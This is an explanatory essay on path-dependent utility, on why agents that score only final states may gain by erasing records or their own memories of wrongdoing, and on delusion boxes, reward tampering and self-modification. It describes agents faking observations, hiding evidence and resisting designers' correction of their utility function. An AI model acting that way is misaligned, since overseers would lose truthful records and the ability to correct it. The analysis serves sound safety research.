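# Path-dependent value and agents that would erase their memory to reach better outcomes

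## States, histories and what an agent remembers

Path-dependent value is value that depends on how a result came about as well as on the result itself. Decision theory usually describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each way things might turn out, so anyone using it has to choose whether to number end results or whole courses of events. The choice matters because an agent that values only the end result can sometimes do best by reaching it in a forbidden way and then destroying the evidence, including its own memory.

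Two neighbours have identical bicycles, but one bought hers and the other stole his. An inventory of their sheds would list the same things, yet most people would say that only the first neighbour has a right to her bicycle. In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) argued that a thief isn't entitled to his loot even if his victims could have given it to him, because justice in holdings "depends upon what actually has happened". He called principles of this kind historical and contrasted them with end-state principles, which judge a distribution only by who has what. He added that an end-state principle does not become historical when someone applies it to a series of snapshots. The series can still leave out how each distribution led to the next.

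### Two steps and two actions

In a small example, an agent starts with an empty purse. At each of two steps, it takes one of two *actions*, earning a coin or stealing one. Either action adds one coin to the purse. The agent then looks inside, and what it sees is its *observation*. A *world state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. This world contains only the purse, so its state is the number of coins.

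A *history* is the whole sequence of events up to a given moment. In *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Roy (2024) writes it as the actions and observations so far, in order. The observations here are always "one coin" and then "two coins", so the four possible histories differ only in their actions. The table shows each history's score under three goals.

| History | Final state | Only the coins count | Each theft costs one | Any theft spoils everything |
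|---|---|---|---|---|
| earn, earn | two coins | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| earn, steal | two coins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| steal, earn | two coins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| steal, steal | two coins | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The goal "only the coins count" is a *utility over final states*. A utility function assigns a number to a description, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here the only input is "two coins", so all four histories get the same number. The other two goals are *utilities over histories*. Their input is the whole row, so they can give different scores to rows with the same ending, but they don't have to. Nozick's remark about snapshots applies here too. In every row the purse holds no coins, then one, then two, so a score based on all three states but not on the actions would still treat the thief and the honest worker alike.

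A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each thing it may remember or observe. Once the environment is fixed, a policy determines how probable each history is, and the *expected utility* of the policy is the average score of the histories, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h)

Here π is the policy, and the sum runs over all histories h. Suppose the agent chooses between earning and stealing at each step with equal probability. Each history has a probability of one quarter, and the expected utility is 2 if only the coins count, 1 if each theft subtracts one, and one half if any theft reduces the utility to zero. A policy of always earning gets 2 under all three goals. So an agent with either history goal has a reason not to steal, while an agent that counts only the coins has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

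*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses the same weighted sum but applies it to "final outcomes", defined as descriptions of the world that capture everything the agent cares about. The word "final" can mislead, because if the agent cares about theft, a final outcome has to include the thefts and not just the state the world ends up in.

The policies an agent can follow also depend on what it can remember. Few agents could store their whole history, and Van Roy describes the usual substitute, a running summary that the agent updates from the old summary, its latest action and the new observation. In his example, an agent at a service counter chooses between fast and slow service by the length of the queue and ignores who arrived when. The summary can also be the full history, which loses nothing. If the agent with the purse keeps only the number of coins as its summary, it cannot follow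 the policy "earn at the second step if you stole at the first", because one coin in the purse looks the same after either action. It also cannot tell, at the end, which row of the table matches its history.

### Rewards, and how they differ from utilities

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from feedback on their actions, usually define an agent's goal with a *reward function*. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a reward as a number that passes from the environment to the agent at each step, and the agent's aim as maximizing the total in the long run. The agent therefore receives each reward in a fairly literal sense, at a definite moment.

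Nobody receives a utility. The online post *Utility versus Reward function* draws the contrast this way: an agent can make good states of the world more probable, and so raise its expected utility, but no utility ever arrives. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places the utility function outside both the agent and its environment. On that account it defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. (The post counts the agent's full record of observations as part of each "world", so its utility functions can distinguish more than a bare count of coins would allow.)

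The two notions are still closely related. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences over histories and shows how to turn a utility into a reward. The reward for a step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Take the goal on which any theft spoils everything, and let an honest first step be worth 1 and a dishonest one 0. Earning at the second step then brings a reward of 1 if the agent also earned at the first, since the utility rises from 1 to 2. If the agent stole at the first step, earning at the second brings a reward of 0. The rewards differ even though the purse holds one coin and the action is the same in both cases. Whoever computes the reward therefore has to know what happened earlier, and Bowling and colleagues point out that in general this takes complete memory of the history.

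The *Markov property* removes that requirement. A process has this property when the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the state has to contain every feature of the past that affects the future.

A *Markov reward* is a score for each step that depends only on the current state and action. If the state is the number of coins, the reward consists of four numbers: one each for earning and stealing with no coins, and one each for earning and stealing with one coin. A history's score is the sum of one number from the first pair and one from the second. The scores of "earn, earn" and "steal, steal" must therefore add up to the same total as the scores of "earn, steal" and "steal, earn", because both totals use each of the four numbers once. The goal that subtracts one for each theft meets this condition, since 2 + 0 = 1 + 1. The goal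 that gives a score of zero if there is any theft does not, since 2 + 0 ≠ 0 + 0, so no Markov reward on this state can reproduce its scores.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows the same obstacle with the task "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal under some Markov reward, then so is any mixture of the two, but the task forbids mixing them.

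How serious this limitation is depends on what one wants from a reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how. The advice is sound for chess, where an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. It is harder to apply when the designer wants the agent to be honest, because how the agent achieves a result is then part of what the designer wants.

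### An agent that forgets nothing

AIXI, a universal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the standard example of perfect memory in the theory of idealised agents. It keeps every action and observation. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and revises the weights as observations come in. To choose an action, it considers each observation that might follow, assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step, averages the resulting scores by their probability, and takes the action with the highest average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all environments under the same weighting, though some may do better in particular environments. No computer could run AIXI.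 Hutter's original agent maximises rewards, which Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, treats as a special case of utility over histories, where a history's utility at each step is the latest reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let the agent maximise any continuous utility over whole histories (roughly, one that a long enough opening stretch of the history nearly determines), so an AIXI of this kind could hold any of the goals in the table. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as believing that it deals with its environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. These beliefs rule out a memory that the environment can alter.

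### The event, the record and the belief

Suppose the stolen coins came from a shop's till that prints its takings on a paper roll. The theft is a past event. The roll, which no longer matches the cash in the drawer, is a record of it. What the shopkeeper and the thief each think happened are beliefs. People confuse the three in ordinary speech, usually without harm. Confusing them here would be a mistake, because an agent can change the record and the beliefs but not the event.

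In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith conflates the past with records and memories of it. When O'Brien asks him under interrogation where the past exists, he answers that it exists in records and in human memories. If the past existed only there, anyone who controlled all the records and memories would control the past as well.

Here, a *record* is any feature of the present state that carries information about the past. Physicists have a more general notion. In *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, a record is a present fact that makes some fact about another time, past or future, almost certain. The Earth's present position and velocity are therefore a record of where it will be as well as of where it has been. Most records do concern the past, however, and Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, asks why there are so many that nobody made on purpose. He shows that three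 conditions together are sufficient: systems that are separate from one another, a past difference in temperature between them, and a long wait before they reach equilibrium. Our universe largely meets these conditions, which is why there are footprints in sand and craters on the moon. The thief also leaves traces he never meant to make, and these remain after he burns the roll, the one record he knows about.

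Here, *memory* means only the records on which an agent's own choices can depend. *The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013) similarly separates passive records, such as fossils and rock strata, which are left over from past events, from memory records, which are indexed in a way that lets them be recovered.

Memory in this sense can be outside the agent. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give the example of Alice, who folds the corner of a page so that she does not have to remember where she stopped reading. They call an observation an artifact if making it guarantees that some different observation came earlier, and they tested the idea on simulated agents that had to find a goal in a grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the floor collected more reward than one with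 64 weights and no visible path. The visible path made up for the first agent's smaller capacity. Their definition requires certainty, so the fold would not qualify if someone else might have made it, even though it would still be some evidence of where Alice stopped.

An agent's beliefs about what it did can differ from the records. A rival might forge the roll to make an honest worker look like a thief, but the worker would still know he had stolen nothing. A thief might also burn the roll and still remember what he did.

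*Erasure* is an action that removes or alters a record without changing the past event it recorded. Burning the roll is erasure, and it leaves the thief's own belief untouched. If he also takes a drug that wipes out his memory of the thefts, that is erasure too, because his memory is a physical part of the present state like any other record, but this time he loses the belief as well. His *remembered history*, the history recorded in his memory, might now read "earn, earn". The true history is still "steal, steal", and he still gets nothing under either of the two history goals in the table when it is applied to what really happened. Under a utility over final states, he gets the honest worker's score once every trace is gone, because honest work could have produced the same state. This is why a reader commenting on *Utility versus Reward function* worried about an agent that would move from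 one world to a better one by a terrible act and then erase its memory of the move.

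## How a goal about final states can reward erasing the record

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* (April 2018) argues that reward functions and utility functions are equivalent over a fixed number of steps. The first commenter challenged this with an example in which world w2 is better than world w1, but moving from w1 to w2 means killing everyone and replacing them with different people who are happier. One can think that w2 is the better world and still think that nobody should make the move.

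The commenter expected an agent with a reward function to act correctly, because a reward function can penalise the move when the agent makes it, and nothing the agent does later undoes the penalty. A utility function that stays the same wherever the agent starts seemed to do worse, because the agent would always prefer to go from w1 to w2 and then erase its memory. The commenter suggested letting the utility function also depend on the agent's current state.

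Someone replied that the erasure makes sense only for an agent that tries to maximise its belief about its expected utility rather than the expected utility itself. They called such an agent "unsalvageable" in any case, because it could edit its memory until it believed all was well.

The rejoinder split w2 into w2a, the world of an agent that started there, and w2b, the world that results when an agent moves there from w1. Only the agent's memory distinguishes the two. If that memory doesn't count as part of the world, the problem looks worse, because the utility function must then give U(w2a) = U(w2b). The answer was that the utility function could take the true sequence of states as its input, regardless of what the agent remembered, and the thread ends with "Ah, misunderstood that, thanks."

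### The two worlds in numbers

Suppose w1 is worth 0 and w2 is worth 10. Moving from w1 to w2 has a moral value of −100. Erasing every trace of the move uses resources worth 1, so w2 is worth 9 afterwards. The agent starts in w1 and can stay, move, or move and then erase. The table gives the score of each option under three utility functions.

| Utility function | Stay | Move | Move and erase | Best option |
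|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the past | 0 | 10 | 9 | Move |
| Charges for the record in the final state | 0 | −90 | 9 | Move and erase |
| Scores the true history | 0 | −90 | −91 | Stay |

An agent with the blind utility kills everyone but erases nothing, because its score is already 10 and erasing can only lower it. The first commenter was therefore right about the move but wrong about the erasure. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a goal of this kind, which assigns values to the state at some final time and gives no reward at earlier steps. In that setting, every policy is optimal if all final states have the same value. Here, if w1 were also worth 10, the agent would have no reason to prefer moving to staying, and still no reason to erase.

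Someone who objects to the killing but can only score final states might write the second utility function. It values world w2 at 10 if w2 contains no record of the killing and at −90 if it contains one. The killing affects the score only through the record it leaves. If the agent erases that record, the final state scores 9, which is higher than any other option.

An agent with this second utility is a counterexample to the reply about belief. It wants the final state to have a high score, which erasing the record really does achieve, and it needn't care what it believes. Before it erases anything, it can correctly predict that its score will be 9. If the record is its own memory, wiping that memory changes something the utility function measures, so the agent isn't fooling itself about the score. The outcome is still not what the person who wrote the utility function wanted. The reply holds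 for the blind utility and for the utility over true histories, since erasing a memory improves neither of those scores.

If utility is defined over true histories, erasure adds a step to a history that already contains the killing. That step lowers utility by 1, so the agent stays in w1. This possibility appears in the last answer in the thread.

### Two senses of "world"

Part of the misunderstanding came from the word "world". In the first comment, w2 has to be a single world state, since the agent can reach the same w2 with or without a massacre. Armstrong's worlds include the agent's full record of observations. In *Utility versus Reward function*, he groups them by history, so that each possible world belongs to exactly one group for a given history length.

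In that second sense, w2a and w2b were different worlds from the start, so a utility function can assign 10 to one and −90 to the other without depending on the agent's current state. Erasure also can't take the agent from one group to the other, because erasing is itself an action and is added to the history, which then contains the move followed by the erasure.

The post includes the history in the world because the agent is part of the world. That reason does not fully support the definition. The agent brings its present memory into the world, so if it has wiped that memory, its presence no longer guarantees that the world contains a full history. The history is sure to remain in the world, whatever the agent does to itself, only if the definition includes it, as the post's does. The post also defines a policy as a rule that takes the whole history as its input, so its agents never forget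 anything and the question of erasure cannot properly arise for them. The commenter who raised it was thinking of an agent whose memory could fail to match what had happened.

So knowing that an agent has a utility function over worlds isn't enough to tell whether it could gain by erasing the record. If worlds are snapshots, its utility depends only on the final state, which rules out the bottom row of the table. If worlds include their true histories, its utility function is really over histories.

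### Why blindness alone is not enough

The first premise of the argument for erasure is that the agent has a utility over final states. As the table shows, this premise gives the agent a reason to move but not to erase the record.

The argument also assumes that someone wants the path to count. A utility function over final states can represent that concern only by attaching it to a present feature that usually accompanies a bad path, such as a memory, a mass grave or an entry in a ledger. The argument then assumes that the agent can remove this feature even though the past event stays the same, and that removing it would reduce the agent's utility less than keeping it would.

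If the second premise is false, the agent is blind and doesn't erase the trace. If the third is false, the trace is permanent, so penalizing the trace works as well as penalizing the event. The fourth is false when erasing is possible but would lose the agent more value than it gains.

A penalty for a record of wrongdoing also applies when the record is false. Suppose an agent has always lived in w2, but its world contains a forged record of a massacre. Under the second utility, its world scores −90, and the agent would give up as much as 100 units of utility to remove the forgery. Under the utility over true histories, the forgery makes no difference. Similarly, if a goal gives a bonus for a record of good conduct, an agent can gain by forging that record whenever doing so reduces its utility by less than the bonus.

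Scoring the start state as well as the end state does not avoid this problem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, study preferences that depend only on the start and end states, which they call path-oblivious. They show that such preferences lead to a utility equal to the change in some function of the state. Here that change is 0 for the agent that was always in w2 and 10 for the agent that came from w1. The agent that killed everyone therefore gets the higher score, as credit for the improvement. It would get the same credit if it had made the people of w1 happier without hurting anyone.

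A weaker condition in the same paper, memorylessness, fits the two-worlds case better. Preferences are memoryless if the path already taken never changes how the agent ranks the possible continuations from its current state. They can still rank two complete histories differently when both end the same way. The utility over true histories in the table meets this condition, because once the agent is in w2, leaving things alone has 1 more utility than erasing, however the agent got there. An agent with this goal can therefore always value histories with the massacre less, without needing to remember the massacre to choose well.

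Other goals over histories do require a memory. In an example from Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, two routes lead to the same state, and which continuation an agent prefers from there depends on the route it took. Someone who thinks that a killer should make amends, and that an innocent person need not, has preferences of this form. An agent with such a goal would lose something by erasing its memory, because it would no longer know whether it owed anyone amends.

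### When erasing pays

Let G be what the agent gains by moving, P the charge for the record, and c the cost of erasing it. With staying set at 0, moving scores G − P, and moving and erasing scores G − c. Moving and erasing is therefore the best option exactly when

c < P and c < G.

The first inequality holds when an agent that has already moved does better to erase the record. The second holds when moving and then erasing is better than staying. The first can hold without the second. If erasing costs 20 instead of 1, an agent that plans ahead stays in w1, since moving and erasing would score −10. But an agent that is already in w2, perhaps by accident, scores −90 if it leaves the record and −10 if it erases it, so it erases.

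The penalty for the record, P, does not appear in the comparison between staying and erasing, so as long as erasure is complete and certain, raising P makes the agent no less likely to move and erase. If P rose from 100 to a million, the agent would still score 9 by moving and erasing, and would still do it.

This changes once erasure can fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability q, and the agent pays c either way. The expected score of moving and trying to erase is

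G − (1 − q)P − c.

An agent that has already moved will try to erase the record if qP > c. Moving raises its expected score only if (1 − q)P + c < G, which with the original numbers means that q must be above 0.91. If erasure fails one time in twenty, the expected score from moving is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and the agent moves. If it fails one time in ten, the score is 10 − 10 − 1 = −1, and the agent stays. The size of the penalty now matters too. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent stays in w1 even if erasure fails only one time in a hundred.

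The same formula covers partial erasure if the charge is proportional to what remains of the record, with q now standing for the share the agent removes. If any surviving trace instead brings the full charge, an agent that can't remove every trace has no reason to remove any. If each trace has its own charge, the agent can remove each trace whose charge is greater than the loss from removing it. Suppose the move leaves ten traces, each with a charge of 10. The agent would lose 1 by removing any of six traces and 15 by removing any of the other four. After moving, it removes the six and accepts the charge for the four, losing 46 in all. It would not make the move for a gain of 10, but it would for a gain of 50, which would leave it 4 ahead.

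The cost c has to cover erasing every trace that would bring the penalty, including traces that nobody made on purpose and traces left by the erasing itself. If actions leave many traces, c could be large. An agent might lose less by leaving the record alone and disabling whatever imposes the penalty. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* mentions this danger for a reward function that has a physical implementation. If an agent modifies the mechanism, the modified version might no longer penalize it for having done so.

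### Erasing because others would react

An agent can also have a reason to destroy a record that isn't part of its goal. The thief in the shop burns the paper roll because the shopkeeper might read it and call the police. His motive is instrumental, since he destroys the record only to affect what happens next.

The blind agent in the two-worlds case can acquire such a motive. Suppose there is an even chance that outsiders will discover the record and retaliate, doing damage worth 5. Moving without erasing then has an expected score of 7.5, while moving and erasing still scores 9, so the agent erases. In general it erases when pL > c, where p is the chance of a reaction that erasing would prevent and L is the loss it would cause. An agent with a utility over true histories also does better by erasing if it has somehow already moved, since its expected score is −92.5 with the record in place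 and −91 without it. A utility over true histories therefore removes the direct incentive to erase but not this instrumental one.

A case where nobody will ever read the record separates the two motives. The blind agent and the agent with a utility over true histories would leave the record in place, but an agent whose utility is lower when the record exists would still erase it.

Nearly all the human evidence is about the instrumental motive. In *Detection Avoidance*, the law professor Sanchirico (2006) criticised theories of law enforcement for counting what the state spends on catching offenders but ignoring what offenders spend on not being caught. His main principle is that a penalty discourages violations, but the larger it is, the more reason it gives those who still commit them to hide what they did.

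An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A fraud brings in 50, and spending x on the cover-up leaves a chance of 1/(1 + x) that someone discovers it. If the fine is 100, the fraudster does best to spend 9, which leaves a one in ten chance of paying the fine and an expected profit of 50 − 9 − 10 = 31. If the fine rises to 400, the fraudster does best to spend 19 on the cover-up, more than twice as much, and still expects a profit of 11. Honesty becomes the better choice only if the fine is larger still, say 900.

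Sanchirico argues that punishing the cover-up as well doesn't end the pattern. It discourages covering up, but it also gives offenders who still do it a reason to hide the cover-up. In the terms used above, the erasure creates a new record with its own charge, and the agent faces the same calculation about whether to erase that one.

His account of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, shows how the calculation can change when p changes. The firm had a standing policy of shredding documents. Early in 2000 it dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money, and by June 2001 its Enron accountants in Houston were working among piles of paper that should have been shredded long before. Then the firm learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission was making inquiries. According to the government's brief to the Supreme Court, Andersen shredded documents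 on site, shipped more to its main office for bulk shredding, and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, at least three times its usual rate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had been too broad.

A firm that shreds documents faces problems that a single agent with a single memory would not. It has to get its employees to do the shredding, and Sanchirico notes that their interests may differ from the firm's. A manager who tells her staff to shred everything might keep a few choice documents at home in case she needs to trade them for leniency. Each private copy raises the chance that the firm's erasure will fail.

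The alternative to erasing a record is not to make one. Lawyers advise clients not to put things in writing, and one railway company told its accident investigators that extensive documentation served "no useful purpose". But people usually keep records because they need them. Jennings (2024), in a law review article, argues that the managers of illegal businesses knowingly keep papers that could convict them because nobody can run a complex and lasting business, criminal or not, without information about its operations and obligations. If such a business erases its records, it also loses the information it still needs.

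A goal that scores only the final state makes it much easier for an agent to erase its records without losing the use of them. If the agent knows when the final moment will come, it can use its records until just before then and erase them at the last step, because the goal doesn't penalize records that existed only earlier. The managers Jennings describes don't know when the investigators will arrive, so they risk someone finding the books for as long as they keep them.

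## Changing the outcome and changing the belief about it

In the thread about the two-worlds case, someone replied that only an agent trying to maximise its belief about its utility would erase its memory. A utility function that penalises records is a counterexample, but maximising utility is still a different aim from maximising the belief about it.

An agent aims at the outcome if it picks the policy π with the highest expected utility, judged by what it knows now:

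E[U | π]

An agent aims at the belief if it picks the policy that will lead its later self to the highest estimate. Let m be all the evidence the later self will have, including its memory, and let Û(m) be the value it will estimate from that evidence. This agent maximises

E[Û(m) | π].

Suppose an agent wants its front door locked overnight. It values a locked door at 10 and an unlocked one at 0, and the lock works only half the time. By morning the agent will have forgotten the evening, so it will rely on a note beside the bed. If there is no note, it will conclude that the door is unlocked.

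| What the agent does in the evening | Expected utility, judged in the evening | Expected estimate in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the lock and notes what happened | 5 | 5 |
| Goes to bed and writes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to bed and writes "locked" | 0 | 10 |

An agent that wants the door to be locked checks the lock, while one that only wants to believe it's locked writes "locked" in the note and goes to bed without checking. If the lock printed the note itself, neither agent could forge it, so both would check the lock.

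In general, if the later self interprets its evidence correctly, its estimates average out to the expected utility. In the first row, it reads "locked" half the time and estimates 10, and otherwise reads "not locked" and estimates 0, for an average of 5. The two aims can therefore lead to different choices only if an action changes the later evidence and the later self doesn't allow for the change. If the agent knew in the morning that it writes "locked" every night without touching the door, it would ignore the note and estimate 0. To fool itself, it has to forget both what it did that evening and its habit of forging notes.

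### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealised agents that can control their own evidence. The agents are modelled on AIXI, so they remember everything and plan perfectly. Their environment consists of an inner environment and a device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action in the inner environment and also gives the box a program, d. The inner environment produces an observation, oᵉ. The box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

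o = d(oᵉ)

At first the program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. The inner environment has no access to the program.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. The reward-seeking agent's utility at each step is its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. It programs the box to make every reward 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which allows for perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), and may use it at a lower P. If r is 0.5, being just over two thirds sure that the box exists is enough.

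The goal-seeking agent receives a one-time utility of 1 when its observations pass a test for success, and each step of delay halves that value. It programs the box to output the shortest series of observations that passes the test. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, the agent fakes success even if it assigns the box a probability only slightly above 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It would make many mistakes while learning about a complicated world, so it has the box output something easy to predict.

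Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The reward-seeking agent needs to change only its reward, so it can still see everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can overwrite an agent's code. Once the box guarantees a reward of 1, the only threat left to the reward-seeking agent is the loss of its code. In the special case that Ring and Orseau analyse, its best policy is the same as that of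 an agent that wants only to survive. The prediction-seeking agent also needs to survive, but to spot danger it has to look at the world, where it will make wrong predictions.

None of these agents needs to have a false belief, despite the name of the box. The program is part of the agent's action, and the agent remembers its actions, so the reward-seeking agent can know exactly why its reward is always 1. It is maximising expected utility as judged now, which is the first of the two aims. It uses the box because its utility depends on observations, which the box does change. A utility function that also depended on the agent's actions could give a low score to using the box. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards.

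### Utility defined on a model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposed a different remedy. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations and actions. Its utility function scores what the model represents, so the observations matter only as evidence about the world.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the idea with an agent that pushes diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. If its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area, its best strategy is to cover the lens with pictures and then go there. If the reward depends on its beliefs about the goal area, the pictures don't necessarily help. The agent saw the grid before it added them, and it can clear the lens later (trying to add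 a fifth picture removes them all). To predict what it will see then, its model has to track the real diamonds.

This remedy depends on the agent's memory. In the 2019 analysis, the agent forms each belief from its previous belief, its latest action and what it observes next, and a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If the agent can erase its memory, it can stop its new beliefs from depending on its earlier ones.

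In the locked-door example, the agent's evening model contains an unlocked door and a plan to forge a note. Forging is worth 0 by that model. In the morning, the agent has only the note as evidence, so it builds a model with a locked door, which scores 10. Hibbard's proposal therefore removes the reason to forge the note if the agent judges its plans by the model it has when it makes them, but not if it tries to maximise the score that its future model will give.

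Judging outcomes by the agent's present model doesn't make its records reliable. Someone else could change the note, and the agent would then unknowingly act on a false account of the past. Using the present model also doesn't help if the utility function penalizes records, since an accurate model would show that erasing the record removes the penalty.

Changing an agent's model can cause problems even when its memory is intact. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a new model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that takes these numbers in a fixed order would then favour the opposite behaviour. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that foresees such changes may have an incentive to preserve its current model.

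### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that can change their own policy or utility function whenever they act. They compared three ways of valuing an action. These differ in the utility function used to evaluate the future and in the policy the agent assumes will choose its later actions.

| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|
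| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | Wants to |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | Indifferent |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)] | Avoids harmful changes |

Here h′ is the history after the agent has acted and the environment has responded, uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one it will have after the action. V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later utility less weight. The first two agents calculate V as if they would keep following the policy π, while the realistic agent uses πₜ₊₁, the policy that its action will produce.

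In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command, because it judges the future by the utility function it will have then. Its value becomes 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens on the board.

The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't account for how the command will change its play. Typing the command and not typing it therefore seem equally good, so the agent might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to play well after the command. Because the agent cares about winning now, it doesn't type the command.

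The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure. Any policy the agent later adopts will then choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those of the initial policy. Switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. An optimal agent therefore wouldn't make the switch. Its next policy is also optimal, so the same reasoning applies at the following step. The result covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.

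Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful modifications, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Such an agent protects its utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it, and will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

The theorem concerns changes to policies and utility functions, so applying it to memory requires an inference. An agent that forgets the evening has in effect switched to a policy that ignores it, because its next action can't depend on what happened then. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, a realistic agent makes this switch only when it loses nothing, as judged by its present utility function. It keeps memories that it needs for later choices and may discard ones that it will never use. It has no reason to forget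 just so that its later self will think well of the past. An agent that lets its later self do the judging, as the hedonistic agent does, can have that reason.

Two of the theorem's assumptions can easily fail for memory. The first is that the utility function doesn't depend on the agent's modifications to itself, which fails if the function assigns penalties based on what the agent's memory contains. The second is that the agent's predictions about the environment don't depend on those modifications, which fails if other people can read its memory and react to what they find. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a similar problem, in which an agent whose reward function others can inspect might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

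Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rule out changes to records outside the agent, so the chess agent could still alter the chessboard program to report success when the agent isn't winning.

### Whether forgetting can change the facts

In the cases so far, forgetting has not changed the facts. An unlocked door stays unlocked when the agent forgets about it. Some writers argue that forgetting sometimes does change the facts, at least from the point of view of the agent who forgets.

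Mitra (2009), in *Changing the past by forgetting*, starts from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. He assumes that the universe always evolves by the same reversible quantum law, that a finite amount of ordinary information can describe any state an observer can find itself in, and that the chance of finding oneself in a particular branch follows the Born rule, the standard quantum rule for probabilities.

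He then imagines a machine that backs up its memory every day. In a given cycle of its clock, it has a probability p of learning that a disaster is coming, in which case it resets its memory to the last backup. When it has no such news, it still resets with probability q. This gives

P(reset) = p + (1 − p)q

P(disaster, given a reset) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, a machine that has just reset has only about a one in ten thousand chance of learning about a disaster when it looks again. Mitra concludes that a machine facing disaster will almost certainly escape if it resets its memory.

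He acknowledges that both formulas would also be true in a classical world, where a machine that reset because of bad news would still face the disaster without knowing it. In the many-worlds case, he argues, the machine's restored state is the same in the branches with a disaster and those without one, so nothing has yet determined which kind it will find. The only way he sees to avoid this conclusion is to assume that the stored memory always differed between the two kinds of branch. He thinks that is unreasonable, since the machine's state of consciousness would then already reflect a disaster it hadn't learned about.

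Soltau's *Interactive Destiny* accepts the argument but points out that it needs an observer who consists only of information. An observer with a body remains tied to the branch its body is in. Soltau tries to extend the argument to people by claiming that a person, too, is just a record of observations. The extension depends mostly on that claim, which someone who thinks people are partly physical has little reason to accept.

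Alexey Turchin's online post *Magic by forgetting* applies the same idea to a person with a rare disease who enters a blank state of mind and forgets the disease. Many copies of the person in parallel worlds enter the same state, and for each sick copy there are a thousand healthy ones. Turchin says that the person should now reason as if chosen at random from all these copies, which gives about a 0.001 chance of still being ill.

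Turchin says the argument works only if there are many worlds or some other kind of multiverse. The person also has to reason as if randomly selected from all identical moments of experience, which philosophers call the strong self-sampling assumption. And personal identity has to depend on a person's present state, not on the path that led to it. The person must also forget having tried to forget, so nobody could observe that the method had worked. Turchin says he has tried the method and doesn't know whether it worked.

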